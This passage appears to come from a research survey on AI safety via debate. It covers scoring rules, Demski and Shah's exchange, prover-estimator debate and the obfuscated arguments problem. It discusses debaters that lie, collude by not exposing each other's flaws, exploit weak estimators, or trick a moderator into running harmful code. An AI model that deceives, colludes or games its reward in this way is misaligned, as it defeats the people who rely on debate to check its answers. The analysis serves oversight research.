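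Kovařík argues that any departure from fully opposed rewards will probably make debaters weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping their combined reward high. He limits the claim to debates that help a person check an AI system's answers, and allows that a penalty for confusing people might suit other uses of argument.

### Demski's scoring rule

Demski reached the opposite conclusion in December 2020, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate a person's values, there is some way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a "defeater". A model trained only to produce defeaters would learn to argue persuasively against almost anything, so some defeaters would be false. He therefore also assumes that every bad argument, including a bad defeater, has a defeater.

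One player opens with a proposal, and then the players take turns. After each turn there is some chance that the debate ends, and it also ends when neither player has more to say. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody were going to refute it. A player gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the other player loses 2. Conceding or making an unconvincing statement earns 0.

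In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first AI answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes. Both finish on −1, although the first AI's proposal survived. If the second AI had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

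Because the points accumulate, a player faces the same incentives late in the debate as at the start, so telling one lie gives it no reason to tell another. But if the debate is decided by a single verdict at the end, a debater that has already lied does best to attack every honest argument its opponent makes, even if this gives it only a slim chance of winning.

The size of the penalty determines when a player concedes. Suppose a player has an argument that will convince the judge at first, and let d be the chance that the next reply defeats it. If we ignore later turns, making the argument is worth 1 − 2d points on average. Conceding is worth 0, so the player should make the argument only if d is below one half. If a defeat took away 1 point instead of 2, making the argument would be worth 1 − d, which is never negative, and the player would have no reason to concede.

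Demski's explanation is that a player can always hope to get the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent will expose a particular lie if it gets another turn. Then d is 0.9, and the lie is worth 0.1 on average with a penalty of 1, or −0.8 with a penalty of 2.

| Chance that the next reply defeats the argument | Value of speaking if a defeat costs 1 | If it costs 2 | If it costs 3 |
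|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

With Demski's penalty of 2, a player loses 0.6 on average by telling a lie that the opponent catches 80% of the time. A player would lose 0.2 on average by raising a true objection that the opponent can wrongly defeat 60% of the time, and so leaves it unsaid. A higher penalty deters more lies but also more true objections, because the expected loss depends on how likely an argument is to be defeated, not on whether it is true.

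Demski's similar estimate allows for refutations that fail to convince the judge. Exposing a lie is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than twice the chance that the opponent then dishonestly refutes the exposure. He writes that turning this into a general argument for honesty would require believing that even the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. He calls this "sketchy math" and points out that lies vary in difficulty, so lying may still be worthwhile in some cases.

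Whether lying is worthwhile also depends on how other players behave. If few players attempt dishonest replies, exposing a lie is safe, so players expose lies and lying becomes less attractive, but lying is safe when few players challenge it. Demski therefore expects the game to have many equilibria and regards finding the honest one as an unsolved problem for training.

Each successful rebuttal lowers the players' combined payoff, so they maximize it, at 0, by never rebutting anything. A subsidy for informing the judge would instead raise the combined payoff.

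Demski could not see how to make a beaten player concede under zero-sum scoring, but he left open that such a rule might exist. One possibility is to double the stakes with each successful rebuttal, so that the first transfers 1 point from the defeated player to the other, the second transfers 2, the third 4 and so on. The first rebuttal is then worth 1 − 2d and the second 2 − 4d, so a player that looks one reply ahead again speaks only if d is below one half. In the kitten debate, the first AI would finish on +1 and the second on −1. An incentive to concede therefore does not in itself require the total payoff to vary. However, this rule would deter the same true objections as Demski's. It would also make rewards very noisy, since the tenth rebuttal would transfer 512 points, and players that looked further ahead might keep arguing to get the last word.

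### Shah's objections

In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah asked what the extra penalty was for. If every dishonest argument has a defeater and the debaters can find it, an honest debater can always answer a lie, so honesty is already an equilibrium when the judge simply picks a winner at the end. If dishonest replies also run out before the debate ends, the honest side always wins and honesty is the only equilibrium.

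Shah gave a fuller argument for debates of unlimited length. Suppose the correct answer can be broken down into smaller and smaller steps until each is simple enough for the judge to check. An honest first player states the steps, its opponent disputes one, and the first player breaks that step down further. Eventually they reach a step the judge can check, and the honest player wins. If the players give their answers simultaneously, honesty guarantees each at least an even chance of winning, which is the most either can guarantee itself in a symmetric zero-sum game.

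Demski replied that the opponent might not dispute any of the steps. Suppose the first player says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into smaller ones. The second player says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. It claims that the first player's argument must contain an error but may be too long to search. If the judge lets the debate turn to the second player's argument, that player can defend 2 + 3 = 6 in the same way, and so on without end. Bob could not do this in the prime-counting game, because he could only point to one of Alice's halves. Shah said he preferred rules that require each side to attack the other's argument. Demski doubted that the existing version of those rules forced this, and Shah suggested exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

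Demski also argued that a player with no honest arguments left does better to start an exchange of convincing falsehoods, which the last speaker wins, than to accept a certain loss. If a loss is worth −1 and each side is equally likely to speak last, the exchange is worth 0 on average. Shah answered that this problem arises only for a second player whose opponent has already given the honest answer, and that developers could still use the first player's answer.

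Demski accepted that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, but called it extremely weak. Players who both tell the truth and stop will draw, but they also draw on average if one of them lies and starts a chain of rebuttals, so a player loses nothing by lying. Point-by-point scoring with a penalty of 1 has the same weakness, because a lie that the opponent is certain to expose earns 1 point and then loses it. Since real opponents sometimes miss a lie, a strategy of lying whenever one would otherwise have to concede could score slightly higher than honesty and spread during training. A penalty of 2 removes this incentive when exposure is certain, because the lie then loses a point overall.

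Shah replied that the penalty also protects liars. Suppose the first player opens with a lie, and the second knows a true objection that the first has a 60% chance of wrongly defeating. Objecting is worth −0.2, so the second player concedes, the lie stands and the first player loses nothing. If the penalty were 1, objecting would be worth 0.4 and the judge would hear the objection. Demski called this "really bad", since his scheme would need the chance of a successful dishonest reply to be below 50% in every case. He suggested that players in a mostly honest population might be too wary of a further refutation to attempt such a reply. Shah asked what would justify assuming a mostly honest population, and Demski said he had no reason to offer.

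Shah's broadest objection applies to every scoring rule that depends only on the judge's reactions. If every argument, true or false, has a counterargument that the judge will accept, the rewards don't distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Every honest strategy then has an equivalent one that sometimes lies, so honesty cannot be the only equilibrium. Shah expected that in such a game, either the first player would say something and the second would concede, or both would produce rebuttals indefinitely and the last speaker would win.

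This objection counts against zero-sum payoffs as much as against Demski's. Either scheme avoids it only if at least some true arguments have no convincing false reply, or if the players get information about honesty from a source other than the judge. Demski was unwilling to assume that such true arguments exist. He thought it safer to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, but that false replies are harder to find than true ones.

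### What Demski conceded and what he kept

If false replies are only harder to find, Demski's case becomes one about training, because players in training, unlike perfect players, would not know every convincing lie. Demski describes a state in which honest strategies are so much stronger that small steps towards lying lose, because beginners lie badly. A model would have to learn the whole skill of lying in a single training step to benefit from it.

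But if convincing lies are hard to find during training, a dishonest player already cannot argue forever, which removes most of the need for the larger penalty. Demski concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for his scoring rule to be useful, and added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* saying that he did not offer much of an argument for non-zero-sum payoffs. Spelling out the assumptions also made him somewhat less confident in debate generally, because it would be hard to become confident that lies are harder to find.

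He still thought the last word was a problem, though probably not one his penalty would solve. Honest equilibria are hard to reach under other schemes too. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report that agents trained in prover-estimator debate, which has zero-sum payoffs, exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into equilibria that conveyed no information.

Demski's point about detecting lies holds up better in the exchange. If the rules never require a player to lie, developers could penalize any lie that a detection tool caught. In his scheme, the second player can concede without proposing anything. Demski notes that this advantage is easily lost, because requiring each player to answer before conceding could force the second to lie whenever the first gives a very good answer.

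Suppose the tool catches a lie with probability q and the fine is F. The lie is then worth 1 − 2d − qF. A lie that the opponent refutes 20% of the time (d = 0.2) is worth 0.6 without the fine, but −0.4 if the tool catches half of all lies and the fine is 2. If the tool never flags true statements, a true objection with the same chance of defeat is still worth 0.6. Shah's broadest objection doesn't apply to the fine, because it makes lies worth less than true objections even when the judge can't tell them apart. Shah allowed for this exception when he wrote that debaters might learn about good and bad arguments by some method outside the debate.

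The fine would also work without Demski's scoring rule, in an ordinary debate where both players may give the same true answer. If the opponent received the fine as a reward, the game would remain zero-sum.

Allowing immediate concession can also leave the models with little practice at defeating dishonest objections. In Demski's honest equilibrium, the players stop as soon as they can because there is nothing to object to, so training produces few long debates. Demski adds that an early concession doesn't show whether the players have reached the right equilibrium. The second player may concede because the first answer is correct, or because it expects a dishonest reply to a true objection, and the transcripts would look the same.

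### Collusion between debaters

Another commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raised what they called the standard argument against non-zero-sum debate, that it may give the debaters an incentive to collude. Demski had already noted that his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma if a convincing false reply is always available. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate. In Demski's game, an attack raises the attacker's score by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Each player finishes on −1 if both attack once, and on 0 if neither does. Two players that expect to keep meeting could therefore do better by not attacking each other's mistakes.

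Demski thought this worry treats the training process too much like a pair of scheming people. If training rewards each choice only for its immediate results, models in a prisoner's dilemma learn to betray each other, because betrayal always earns a higher immediate reward. His scoring suits this kind of training, since the points for a statement depend only on the judge's reaction to it and on the next reply. Evan Hubinger's market-making proposal, described in a later section, also suits it. Demski accepted that some training methods produce cooperation and said developers would have to avoid them. He also accepted that a model might develop goals of its own and collude to pursue them, which would need a different remedy.

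Short-sighted training would prevent bargains in which a player gives up points now for favours later, but not the silence that Shah described. The players in Demski's game take turns, so the penalty deters lies only if a player looks at least one reply ahead. Such a player will also stay silent when its true objection would probably fail. The two players then behave as if they had agreed not to challenge a lie, although neither has considered anything beyond the next turn.

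This matters for a check on collusion proposed in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. In the kind of game they consider, a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could earn more in that same debate by pointing it out. So if developers could show that trying further strategies would bring no significant gain, they would have some evidence that the debaters were not colluding. Nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. Under Demski's payoffs, the check could pass even when a debater ignores a flaw, because pointing it out may lower the debater's reward.

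A commenter on Kovařík's post pointed out that two players with exactly opposite goals may still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Suppose each debater believes the judge has a 70% chance of reading an ambiguous statement in its favour. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each expects to gain 0.4 from the ambiguity, so neither has a reason to clear it up. Kovařík replied that copies of the same model would mostly share the same beliefs.

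*The “AI Debate” Debate* suggests guarding against debaters that pursue aims outside the game by sealing off the human moderator and ending the debate when the moderator leaves. The debaters would then have no incentive to trick the moderator into going out and running harmful code, because the result would be settled before the code ran.

Later proposals for non-zero-sum debate mostly try to prevent collusion by making payoffs depend on the correct answer. Elasky and colleagues describe a game in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposer. If they disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if their answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses if it is right. The penalty removes the benefit of agreeing on a convincing falsehood, but applying it requires someone to know that the shared answer is false. As of June 2026, Elasky and colleagues had tested only prompted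 models and planned to train models under both this rule and zero-sum payoffs.

This rule may also make the critic object too often. Suppose every gain and loss is 1, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the proposer's answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Agreeing has an expected payoff of −0.4, because the critic loses 1 if the answer is wrong and gains nothing if it is right. Disagreeing has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The critic therefore does better by disagreeing, even though it thinks the answer is probably right, and the same holds for any probability below two thirds. Rewarding both players with 1 when they agree on a correct answer would fix this. The expected payoff of agreeing would rise to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the critic would agree whenever it thought the answer more likely right than wrong.

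*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) goes further by giving both debaters the same aim of reducing the judge's uncertainty about the correct answer. It argues that such collaboration is provably better than competition, but the comparison assumes that competing debaters send uninformative messages while collaborating ones seek the truth. Kovařík and Demski were arguing about how to produce truth-seeking debaters when the only available signal is what convinces the judge.

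## Debates scored as bets on probabilities

Participants in the dispute over concession mostly assumed that a debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that debaters often cannot. They had people debate physics questions recursively. A debater broke its claim into sub-claims, one of these became the next topic, and this repeated until the debate reached a sub-claim the judge could settle. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither could say where.

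### The obfuscated arguments problem

A person can know that a number has factors without knowing any of them. If an odd number n is prime, then 2 to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two very large random primes.

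A dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime, splits the possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither range contains a factor. Its opponent has run the test and knows that one of these statements must be false. The opponent can't always tell which, because it could then factor the number by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges. It has to guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If it guesses wrong once, the debate ends on a true statement and the dishonest debater wins. In the prime-counting game described earlier, Bob could always find the false half because the numbers were small enough to count.

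Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. They worry because, in the physics debates, they could build similar arguments for every question they had been studying.

They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, the first statement is false, and if A is true, the second is. The debater then splits each statement in two the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false, and an honest opponent can only say that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

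A dishonest opponent could also say that a long argument probably contains an error when it is entirely correct. Whether or not there is an error, the judge sees one debater vouching for every step and the other saying that there is probably a mistake somewhere. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a final statement was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

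Barnes and Christiano found that debaters are rewarded for overconfidence when the judge just picks a winner, so they had debaters state probabilities and scored them with a proper scoring rule. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater that says 99.99% looks better than one that says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. With a logarithmic rule, the honest debater scores 0.02 lower in each of those cases but 5.3 higher in each of the other two, so it averages about 0.09 higher. But a scoring rule can't help a debater that has no idea which of a thousand statements is false, because the judge checks only one of them.

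Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having the first debater write out its whole argument, so it only works for arguments short enough to write out. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the new role to that of a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

### The steps of prover-estimator debate

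Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if more than half of 12 published studies are sound and favourable. A study counts as sound and favourable if more than half of 12 checks on it succeed, and a person can judge each check directly. In the version of the protocol revised in July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
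2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into sub-claims, here one for each study.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. They must form a joint distribution, which covers every combination of true and false sub-claims, so that the estimator can express beliefs such as "exactly one of these is wrong, but I don't know which".
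4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with that study and its checks.
5. When the debate reaches a single check, the prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and a person judges the check.

At the last step, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence that the person judges. The prover therefore can't tailor its evidence to the path the debate took.

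The prover's reward in each round is

r^k × s × (m − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and s is −1 if the prover said "too high", +1 if it said "too low" and 0 if it said "about right". In the last round, m is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, a program draws answers to the sub-claims at random from the estimator's distribution, and m is 1 if those answers make the current claim true. In these rounds, the prover is betting that the estimator's new probabilities will contradict its old one. The number k counts down from d, the depth of the debate, to 0. Because r is a fraction below 1, the stakes rise as the debate nears the human check. The prover also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

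With r = 1/4 and two levels of sub-claims, the stakes are:

| Stage | Stake | The prover's reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/64 | Whether the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer |
| Studies | 1/16 | The gap between that probability and the one implied by the estimates for the studies |
| Checks | 1/4 | The gap between the estimate for the chosen study and the one implied by the estimates for its checks |
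| Human check | 1 | The gap between the estimate for the chosen check and the person's verdict |

### The last round as a bet

In the last round k is 0, so the reward is s × (m − p). In the earlier example, the estimator gives 0.9 and the prover answers "too high". The prover then gains 0.9 if the person finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the person finds it true. This is the same as selling a ticket for 0.9 that pays 1 if the person finds the claim true. Answering "too low" would be the same as buying that ticket for 0.9.

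Let q be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the prover knows. The prover's expected reward is 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.9 − q for saying "too high" and q − 0.9 for saying "too low". If it chooses the better answer, its expected reward is |q − 0.9|, the gap between q and the estimate. If q is 0.6, for example, it says "too high" and gains 0.3 on average. The estimator loses the same amount on average, and it can reduce this loss to zero only by reporting q.

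A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would also make q the best report, but it penalizes a forecaster's error whether or not anybody notices it. Here the estimator is penalized only if the prover bets in the right direction. Against a prover that always said "too high", the estimator would do best to report 0, whatever it believed. The estimator's honesty therefore depends on an opponent that responds to its numbers and knows at least as much about the claim. The advantage is that no sponsor has to fund a reward. The estimator resembles a market maker that quotes a price, must buy or sell one ticket at that price, and covers its own losses. The market makers described in a later section pass their losses on to a sponsor.

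Bets of this form have a longer history in statistics. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) studied a game in which a sceptic tests a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own odds. If the sceptic stakes s, its capital changes by s × (y − p), where p is the forecaster's probability for an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. They proved that if the sceptic announces in advance how much it would bet at each probability, and this amount varies smoothly with the probability, the forecaster can always choose a probability at which the sceptic gains nothing. For example, if the sceptic would bet on the event at probabilities below 0.6 and against it at probabilities above 0.6, the forecaster chooses 0.6, and the sceptic doesn't bet.

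The forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the event. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of foreseeing the future. Its simplest example tests whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The forecaster passes almost perfectly by predicting that each outcome will repeat the previous one. Forecasts that do well against one kind of bet may be useless for other purposes. An estimator trained this way only needs to be accurate enough that its opponent can't find fault with it.

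### How the estimator survives an obfuscated argument

That limited accuracy is enough to handle an obfuscated argument. When the prover claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check. If the prover picks a range, that range probably contains no factor, and the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another split into ten, the estimate is off by about 0.01. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't do much better.

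Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this kind of result for every strategy the prover might use, a guarantee they call soundness. For each fixed prover, they construct a suitable estimator. They start by giving every combination of answers equal probability, then look for a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth on average over many questions. The tests are small programs that can query the prover. Whenever a test succeeds, they adjust the estimator's probabilities to remove the difference. After a limited number of corrections, no test succeeds, and the prover cannot predict the direction of the estimator's errors well enough to profit. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting can produce probabilities with a closely related property, outcome indistinguishability.

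Nobody could train an estimator by following these steps, because each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that a suitable estimator exists and that it need not be enormously larger than the prover. Their bound on its size still grows quickly with q, which here means the number of sub-claims in each round, because the estimator has to represent all 2^q combinations. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 69 billion for 12 studies. A trained model might be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

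### Stability

The estimator can also treat an honest prover's correct argument as if it were obfuscated. Suppose a proof has ten steps, all correct, and its conclusion fails if any step fails. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 10% chance of being wrong. Each of these estimates is off by only 0.1, but the estimator's verdict that the conclusion fails is completely wrong.

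Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to e in the probabilities of its sub-claims lead to an error of at most ρe in the probability of its conclusion. The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10, because an error of 0.1 in each step can add up to an error of 1 in the conclusion.

The drug argument is more robust. Suppose 8 of the 12 studies are sound and favourable. Overturning the conclusion takes at least two errors among those eight. If the chance that each study is wrong is at most e, the expected number of errors is at most 8e, so the chance of two or more is at most 4e and the stability parameter is 4.

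The July 2026 version corrects the definition of this condition. An earlier version limited changes in the sub-claims' conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The new definition limits changes in marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim by itself). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

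The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so the stakes multiply by ρ in each round. The drug example shows why. Suppose the drug works and all the checks are as favourable as the studies. The estimator starts by giving "yes" a probability of 0.3, which is off by 0.7, and the honest prover says "too low".

If the estimator now gives accurate probabilities for the studies, those probabilities imply that the drug works, and the estimator loses 0.7 × 1/16, or about 0.044. To avoid this loss, it must give probabilities that also imply 0.3. It must then assign a probability of at least 0.7 to two or more of the eight good studies being bad, so its errors across the eight average at least 0.7 × 2/8 = 0.175. The prover picks the study with the largest error. If the estimator corrects itself at this stage, it loses at least 0.175 × 1/4, again about 0.044. If it stays consistent once more, its error on some check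 is at least about 0.044, and it loses that amount in the last round at full stake.

The estimator thus loses at least 0.044 wherever it stops. Doubting the drug at the start reduced its opening loss by only 0.7 × 1/64, or about 0.011, so it would have done better to be honest from the beginning.

If the argument is less stable than the stakes were designed for, the estimator can lose less by lying than by telling the truth. With the same stakes and two levels of ten-step proofs, it could deny a true conclusion outright while its error shrank from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01. It would lose 0.01 at the human check, but it would have lost 1/64, or about 0.016, by admitting the truth at the start.

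### The theorems and the size of the margin

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three main results, all about yes-or-no questions where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could in principle check step by step.

- **Completeness.** If the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim that comes up, and its argument is ρ-stable at every level, it has a strategy with an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. If these conditions each hold for all but a share γ of questions, the guarantee holds for all but 2γ.
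- **Soundness.** For every prover strategy, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The number η can be as small as the designer likes, but the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η². This result does not require stability.
- **Equilibrium.** The game is one in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then gives its best reply, known as a Stackelberg game. If the prover's ability to answer and the stability of its argument each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, then in every approximate equilibrium the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The approximation must also be closer than ε/ρ^(d+1), and η must equal that amount.

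The third result follows from the other two. A prover that answers 10% of questions wrongly can expect to earn at most slightly more than 0.9/ρ^(d+1) from an estimator that replies well. The prover could earn nearly 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, so it is not at an equilibrium.

If an honest prover has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol may reject that answer. This makes the protocol less useful but does not protect dishonest provers, because the soundness bound applies whether or not their arguments are stable.

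With a stability parameter of 4 and a depth of 2, the guaranteed reward is 1/4³ = 1/64. A prover that is always wrong can expect at most η, so the guaranteed difference between always being right and always being wrong is slightly under 1/64, even though a single bet can win or lose almost 1. If rewards vary between debates by about 0.25 for other reasons, it takes about 256 debates to reduce the standard error of the average reward to 1/64. Multiplying every reward by 64 would not help, because it would also multiply the noise by 64. With a depth of 5, the guaranteed reward falls to 1/4,096.

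A smaller margin also requires stricter assumptions. For the equilibrium theorem to guarantee 95% correct answers, ε must be 1%. At a margin of 1/64, the prover's ability to answer and the stability of its argument may then each fail on only one question in 6,400. The players must also be within 1/6,400 of their best replies. Since η must be 1/6,400 too, the bound on the estimator's size grows by a further factor of about 41 million.

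Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with ordinary recursive debate, where an opponent that can't locate the flaw picks sub-claims at random. With 12 sub-claims at each of two levels, that opponent would find a single flaw in one debate out of 144. They estimate that prover-estimator debate needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, here 16, to give a useful training signal. Noise could raise that number, but the advantage over random search grows with depth as long as ρ is well below the number of sub-claims.

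They also suggest that developers could use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, since the average should fall below a known level if the prover often answers wrongly. This test relies on a well-trained estimator, because a prover could also earn a high reward by exploiting a weak one. They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. When Guan and Hou tried to train the protocol, as a later section describes, they trained the estimator using a Brier score against supplied answers, not its losses to the prover.

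### Objecting to a sensitive argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that doesn't use bets. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her statements must imply her answer, or she loses at once. Bob may then object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the process repeats. At the end, a person judges one claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

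Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of her two thirds at random, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a lie. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects to the argument instead.

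Bob calculates an argument's fractional block sensitivity to decide whether it is too sensitive. He gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. In the drug example, any two errors among the eight good studies overturn the conclusion, so each of the eight gets a weight of 1/2 and the sum is 4. In the ten-step proof, each step needs a weight of 1 and the sum is 10. These sums match the stability parameters found earlier, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the two quantities are always equal.

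Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, which add up to at most ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she has misdescribed have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He then has a false claim to pursue at the next level, and over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For the drug question this is 1/16, so a single debate would often miss a false answer, but 47 debates would catch it with probability 95%. At a depth of 5, about 3,100 debates would give the same probability, whereas the full argument would contain 248,832 final claims.

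Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that errors are rare on average over many questions, so a particular false answer might reliably succeed. In the new protocol, Bob has this chance of catching Alice on every question she answers falsely, and he doesn't need to adapt his strategy to hers. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both players.

An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so she can't do better. Bob's prescribed strategy of picking at random is close to dominant only after enough repetitions to make catching a lie nearly certain. In a single debate, he would do better to go straight to the lie if he happened to know where it was.

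Alice's guarantee also depends on having an argument that isn't too sensitive. Suppose the limit is 4 and only 7 of the 12 studies support the drug. The drug still counts as working, but one error would overturn the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 7 and an honest Alice loses at once. If she falsely claims that 8 studies support it, her argument passes the test, and Bob picks the study she lied about only one time in eight. Repeating the debate would probably expose the lie, but in a single debate Alice does better by overstating her evidence than by describing it accurately.

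Bob's role is also much simpler here. In the 2018 proof he had to know which of Alice's statements was false, and in prover-estimator debate he has to give probabilities that she can't profitably bet against. Now he only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims and pick at random, which a fixed program might be able to do. For this class of questions, the random checks put the pressure on Alice, and rewarding Bob for beating her may add little.

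Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*. In one of their settings, a single model proves to a checker that it has correctly carried out a computation in which some steps require human judgement. They assume that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgements changed, so the checker can test just a sample. Li and colleagues point out that this assumption is a special case of low sensitivity in which every judgement gets the same weight, although the two frameworks otherwise differ. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right would not mean much.

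### The limit on what any such protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose that every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that all the final claims are different, and that the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it. Suppose also that Bob is honest and that he and the judge can see the whole argument. If they make m queries in total, then for any checking strategy, some set of errors would reverse the answer, and they would notice it with probability at most m/ρ^d.

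With one query about the drug studies, for example, there is always a pair among the eight good studies for which the checkers have at most a 1/4 chance of looking at either one. Errors in both would overturn the conclusion. To be right at least 95% of the time whether or not such errors are present, the checkers need at least 0.9ρ^d queries, which is 15 for the two-level drug argument. The protocol uses the 47 debates above, each of which ends in one human judgement. The number of debates it needs grows with sensitivity and depth at the same rate as the lower bound.

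Because the proof already assumes that Bob is honest, no change to his pay could reduce the number of queries. Better incentives can make him search as well as possible, but they don't give him information about where to look. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might get around this limit by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or that a protocol might use some knowledge of how human judgement works instead of treating it as a black box. Chen and colleagues take the second approach for sources of answers with a simple algebraic structure, such as a database encoded as a polynomial, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program.

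How useful both protocols are then depends on how many important questions have arguments that survive a few errors. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about empirical science and law, where conclusions often rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Because a mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, they suggest having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and using debate for the rest.

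## Zero-sum contests between forecasters

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator reports honestly because an opponent can bet against its probabilities. When the answer to a question will eventually become known, a simpler zero-sum rule also rewards honesty. Each forecaster states a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives its own proper score minus the average score of the other forecasters. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced payments of this kind.

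In a zero-sum contest, each forecaster's payoff can be its own score minus the average of the others' scores. With n forecasters, each score is added once to its owner's payoff, and 1/(n − 1) of it is subtracted from each of the n − 1 other payoffs, so the payoffs sum to zero. A forecaster's report does not affect the others' scores, so the report that maximizes its expected score also maximizes its expected payoff. Under a proper scoring rule, that report is its true belief.

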